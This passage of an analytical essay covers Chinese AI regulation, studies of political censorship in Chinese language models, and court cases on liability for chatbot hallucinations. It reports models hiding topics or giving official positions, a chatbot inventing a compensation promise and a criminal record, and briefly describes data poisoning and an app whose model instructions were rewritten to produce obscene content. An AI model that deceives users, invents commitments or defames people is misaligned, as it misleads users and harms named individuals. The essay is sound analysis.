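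When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 points, to about 20, partly because the models avoided requests without refusing outright. They redirected the user or hedged heavily in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals widens the gap again, but not to its original size. The requests asked for help with political activity, so the experiment is better evidence about the ban on political content than about how truthfully the models report facts.

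Omission is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what a full answer would contain. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or a point of praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's model rarely refused but omitted more.

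The finding about Baidu is tentative. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures could be compared on accusations and praise relating to crimes, because the models agreed too rarely about the rest. Baidu's model also writes short answers, which leave more out, and most of the models that set the benchmark were Western. Noels and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from outside China. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures, and Google's Gemini with its standard safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

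Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions by comparing DeepSeek R1's final answers with the reasoning it writes out first. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics drawn from an archive of censored articles. It returned an error or a blank for 12 of them (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the final answer contained none of the topic's key words, although the reasoning had used them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, but those had nothing to do with China, so the test can't distinguish censored subjects from Chinese subjects in general. It can also count an answer as an omission when the answer discusses the topic in other words.

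Qiu and colleagues' 1.9% is not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek, because the two studies asked different questions and counted refusals differently. Pan and Xu included short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as outright refusals.

DeepSeek R1 can also replace an answer with the government's position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10,030 English questions and posts that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in 2.7%. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it said Taiwan had always been part of China and left out the movement's history. The team selected these prompts because R1 censored them, so the percentages don't measure how often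 R1 censors.

The selection of questions mattered. Naseh and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models refused about 83% of an earlier collection of questions on sensitive Chinese topics. Many of those questions asked for something harmful, so counting every refusal as political censorship would have greatly overstated the extent of censorship.

The evidence for false statements is thinner. Pan and Xu classed about 22% of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models they could assess. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American ones. The "completely inaccurate" category also includes answers that avoid the main point or challenge the question. In the clearest fabrication, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

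### What regulation can and cannot explain

The link to regulation is strongest for refusals, because the standard specifies which subjects providers must cover and how often their models must refuse. Pan and Xu add two pieces of indirect evidence. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers do not fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the Interim Measures took effect, also refused far less than the others, though this may instead be because it was developed in an academic setting.

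None of these studies proves that the rules caused the behaviour. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational, and Liu and colleagues make no causal claim about regulation. Their 62-point gap shows that the Chinese models treat China differently, but the cause could be the law, a company's own caution or the training data. The American models also showed a gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy, which Chinese registration tests are unlikely to explain.

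Training data is one possible explanation for both groups. Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese internet and filled others with official accounts, and developers everywhere train on that text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) reported on research into Chinese state influence on American models and noted that the research does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating them. Pan and Xu found that models refused more in Chinese than in English, which fits this explanation, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger.

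Omissions and official-sounding answers could come from the data, a company's later training or a filter, and testing the finished model usually can't show which. False statements are the hardest to trace. No clause in the Interim Measures or the standard requires a model to invent a career for Liu Xiaobo. A filter might have blocked the true answer, or the model might have been trained on so little about him that it guessed. Pan and Xu acknowledge both possibilities. In the second case, the answer is an ordinary hallucination that censorship of the training data made more likely.

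## Enforcement by regulators and courts, 2023 to 2026

The Interim Measures left officials free to decide how strictly to treat a model's ordinary mistakes. The enforcement they have published since then mainly concerns banned content, missing labels and people who use AI to deceive, and none of it concerns ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes have reached the courts because a user, and a man about whom a model had made false statements, sued the companies responsible.

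### Labels and the 2026 campaign

In March 2025 the CAC and three other departments issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), providers must add both a visible label and one embedded in the file. Platforms must check uploads for the embedded label and put a prominent warning on anything that is, or seems to be, AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it. These rules do not directly address accuracy, since the labels are the same whether or not the content is correct.

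In April 2026 the CAC began a two-phase campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase, which dealt largely with products, targeted companies that had not registered their models, platforms with weak safety checks, missing labels, and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material where a model will learn from it. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, removed over 6 million items of content and dealt with more than 26,000 accounts, according to a CAC notice published by Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also took down nine open-source data sets.

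Of the problems that enforcement has targeted, data poisoning is the most closely related to accuracy. DeepSeek, for example, added software that checks for anomalies during data collection and preparation. But this protects a model only against deliberate manipulation.

The second phase focused on what people publish. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by 2 September officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals must cover the second phase alone, because officials had already removed more than 6 million items in the first. They acted against almost twice as many accounts as in the first phase, but about a sixth as many products.

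The CAC's notice on this phase, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), gives examples under seven headings. Six concern social media accounts that had posted content such as fake disaster footage, imitations of public figures and lurid rewritings of classic novels. The seventh concerns platforms hosting AI agents whose profiles or conversations contained sexual material or other content harmful to minors. Operators who refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal or closure.

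Neither notice lists a penalty imposed on a provider simply because its model got a fact wrong, and none of the police or court cases described below involves one. Such penalties may still exist, because the notices give only totals and selected examples. Officials can also put pressure on a company without fining it, for example by summoning it for talks, as Guangdong's regulators did. But the CAC published the second-phase examples as a warning to others, and it would have had good reason to include a penalty for an ordinary error if it wanted providers to fear one.

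### Police cases and a criminal conviction

The police mostly pursue people who spread rumours. On 18 August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity arm released 14 cases of rumours about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Several involved AI. Two men had made fake videos of car crashes. Another, in Yangzhou, had falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

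The ministry released ten more cases on 24 November. In one, an internet user surnamed Ma made a fake video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon collapsing as people fled. Police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma, a category that ranges from bail to detention before trial. Others received administrative penalties for faking a production line for toxic rice and a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes six of the ten cases, all against the person who made or used the content, and mentions no action against the companies that supplied the tools.

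Ma's video resembles the travel app's story of a collapsed bridge, but a more accurate model would not have prevented the video, because Ma deliberately used the tool to make false footage. Nobody wanted the travel app's story to be false, and the police cases don't show how officials would treat the company in that situation.

Providers face serious punishment when they set out to produce banned content. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai upheld prison terms for two people behind Alienchat, a companion app, one of four years and the other of eighteen months, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). They had connected the app to a foreign language model and rewritten its standing instructions to make it produce obscene conversations. The app had more than 116,000 registered users and took in about 3.63 million yuan in fees. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats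 from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene. Because the defendants wanted this output, the case is a poor guide to how a criminal court would treat a company whose model produced banned content by accident.

### The invented campus

China's first ruling on liability for a hallucination came from the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app replied that the university did have such a campus and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After Liang gave it details from the university's website, the app acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to the legal newspaper 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). He sued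 there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim and announced the outcome on 29 December 2025. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, relies on the court's own account of the judgment, which was still not public in February 2026.

The offer of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality in China, so it can't make a promise of its own or act as someone's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce any such policy, and the court held that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated sentence as a commitment.

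The harder question was whether Liang had to prove that the defendant was at fault for the false information. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes, however careful it was. Under the ordinary rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the defendant pays only if it was at fault. Product liability would have brought back much of the April draft's duty of result, at least where a falsehood caused harm.

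The court chose the fault rule. It classified the chatbot as a service because the Interim Measures treat generative AI as one, and because a tool with no specific purpose has no workable quality standard. It also said that information usually isn't dangerous enough to justify strict liability, that providers can't adequately foresee or control what a model generates, and that a stricter rule might hold back the industry. The head of the court's cross-border trade division warned in 浙江法治报 of a "chilling effect" on innovation.

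A company can't predict which of its model's answers will be false, but it knows that some will be, and developers can greatly reduce how often a model guesses. A company therefore shouldn't escape liability merely by showing that it did not expect a particular error. This is consistent with the fault rule, because a court can ask whether the company did enough to reduce guessing.

The standard for fault depends on the type of content. The court held that providers must review illegal and harmful content strictly. For ordinary inaccuracies, it read Article 4(5) as a duty of conduct. It found, as critics of the April draft had, that checking the accuracy of all of a general chatbot's output would exceed current technology, because users ask so many unpredictable questions.

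The provider must still warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and warn them again at the right moment when a professional question affects someone's safety or property. It must also use the accuracy measures common in its industry. Services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling must meet a higher standard. The defendant had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and uses them in its replies. It had also completed its filing and security assessment.

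The filing is weak evidence that the chatbot was accurate, because the tests behind it give accuracy little weight. Industry practice can also be a low standard, because if every company tolerated a high rate of guessing, each could cite the others to show that it met the standard. Neither published account of the case mentions how often the chatbot was wrong.

Liang also failed to prove harm. He argued that he had missed the chance to apply and spent time checking facts because of the error, but he offered no evidence, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision. He would therefore have lost even if the company had been careless. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers point out that the ruling does not settle what a provider must do to prevent serious harm, such as a user's death or mental injury.

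### The invented conviction

On 25 September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's search suggestions linked his name to words such as "sentenced". Baidu's AI answer stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe beside the text, according to Securities Times' *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*, a reprint from Workers' Daily.

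Li sent Baidu a formal letter and complained repeatedly through a company hotline and a Beijing government hotline, but the main false claim never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). He sued for deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress.

Baidu replied that hallucinations are unpredictable accidents of a young technology, and that a neutral technology supplier should not be liable for them. On appeal, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court found Baidu at fault because its answer clearly identified Li and was bound to lower his standing. Baidu had to apologise in writing but paid no compensation, because the technology was at an early stage and the company had taken some remedial steps.

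In both cases, liability depended on whether the provider was at fault. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the Nanjing ruling as stopping short of strict liability. The outcomes differed mostly because the facts of the cases were different.

Liang claimed a purely financial loss. The Hangzhou court held that such a loss does not by itself show that anyone acted unlawfully, so he also had to show that the company had broken a duty of care. Li's claim concerned his reputation, which the Civil Code protects as a personal right, and an invented prison sentence is especially damaging to a lawyer.

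Liang also received his false answer in a private conversation, whereas Baidu's system combined text and a photograph and displayed them publicly in search results. The Nanjing court treated the operator as the content's producer and publisher, with a higher duty to review it and prevent harm.

Li's complaints also mattered, though it is unclear from the published summaries how much weight the court gave them. Unlike Liang, who had argued with the chatbot, Li had written to Baidu. After receiving his letter, the company could hardly call a repetition of the same falsehood unforeseeable.

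Xu Minchuan, a law scholar at Southeast University, argues in Legal Daily that Baidu could have prevented the error, because defamatory claims of this kind are a known, high-risk category. Other scholars there propose that providers draw statements about crimes from an authoritative database or confirm them with several sources. This is far more practical than checking everything, because a filter can pick out answers that connect a person's name with a conviction and block those that no court record supports.

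On this reasoning, the travel app's provider would probably not be liable to the user for the invented bridge collapse unless she could prove both a loss and a lack of care. If the app's output had included a false claim that a real, named engineer went to prison over the nine deaths, the engineer's case would look much more like Li's.

### Users who publish and tools built to deceive

Courts have expected more checking from people who publish AI content. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user whose AI-generated videos falsely claimed that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. The court, ruling on a suit by the host's agency, held that users must verify AI content before publishing it and ordered an apology and compensation, according to China Daily. In Hangzhou's Binjiang district, a blogger had to pay 30,000 yuan over an AI-written article that presented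 an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company, Securities Times reports. In July 2026 a court in Yichang reprimanded a lawyer who had filed invented and altered legal materials that an assistant had gathered with AI, according to Jimu News' *案号是假的，案例是错的* (2026).

This is stricter than what the Hangzhou Internet Court required of the chatbot company, but the difference is reasonable because a blogger has only one article to check and chooses to publish it.

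A provider can lose this more lenient treatment if it designs its product to deceive. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan to a social media platform because their writing tool mass-produced fake product recommendations in the platform's style. Members paid between 40 and 168 yuan for the tool, which could write a post of several hundred words with one click. The companies called the tool neutral technology, but according to Jiang (2026), in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, assistant judge Zhang Zongbin said its use was not neutral. The court considered, among other things, whether the service encouraged people to publish posts with no basis in real experience. The problem was again the tool's purpose, since a model that never hallucinated could still write a fake review on request.

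### How far provider liability should go

Chinese scholars disagree about whether a chatbot's words count as the provider's own. Under the Civil Code, a platform that merely carries other people's posts is generally liable only if it knew or should have known of the harm, or ignored a notice from the victim. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) that AI companies can't use this protection. Cheng reasons that an AI system has no property with which to pay for harm, so someone else must be liable for what it produces. The provider is the obvious candidate because it chooses the data, labels and algorithms that shape every output.

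Xu Wei, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, has opposed treating AI companies as content providers, because they control their output less closely than a publisher does. Cheng accepts that users, third parties and the limits of technology may share the blame, but would consider these when deciding fault. Cheng's approach seems better. A provider's weak control over individual sentences is a reason to expect less of it, but its model generates them, so it is not simply passing on someone else's words.

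Cheng also limits liability. A false statement harms a person's reputation only if someone else learns of it, so a criminal conviction invented by a chatbot counts as published only if at least one person other than the victim reads it. To decide whether a provider was negligent, Cheng would first ask whether it broke a duty laid down by law. If it did not, Cheng would have the court weigh the facts against the state of technology at the time.

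There is less agreement about remedies. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages should be low because the provider is merely negligent and a chatbot conversation usually reaches few people. He would normally exclude compensation for distress. He considers an apology unsuitable and would prefer the provider to send a correction to users who saw the falsehood. The Nanjing court agreed with him on damages but ordered an apology. A correction might have helped Li more, since it would have reached the people who had read about his supposed conviction.

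In Legal Daily, Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, praises the lack of damages because it gives companies room to make mistakes and improve. But it leaves people like Li, who spent time on repeated complaints and two rounds of litigation, without compensation. If victims can expect no more than a written apology, few will sue, and companies will have little financial reason to prevent further errors.

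Other proposals would make it easier for victims to win. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, would presume that a defendant that processes personal information is at fault unless it shows it was careful. If nobody can tell whether a provider or a user caused the error, Zhu would have everyone who might have caused it share the compensation. This follows a Civil Code rule on objects that fall from buildings, under which the possible culprits compensate the victim. Sharing compensation this way could make a careful company or an innocent user pay for someone else's error.

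Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, keeps the fault rule but proposes disclosure of evidence to ease the victim's burden of proof. This addresses a weakness in the Hangzhou approach. Users can't normally see a company's test results or error logs, and without them users would find it very hard to show that the company's accuracy measures were inadequate. Wu would also exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability.

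Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes the courts' direction as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". In his comment on the Hangzhou case for 浙江法治报, Cheng argues that providers have a duty of result for illegal content, so a single illegal answer establishes fault, but a duty of conduct for accuracy. The travel app's operator could therefore defend itself by showing that the app had looked up sources and warned its users, unless the court classed the invented bridge collapse as "false and harmful information".
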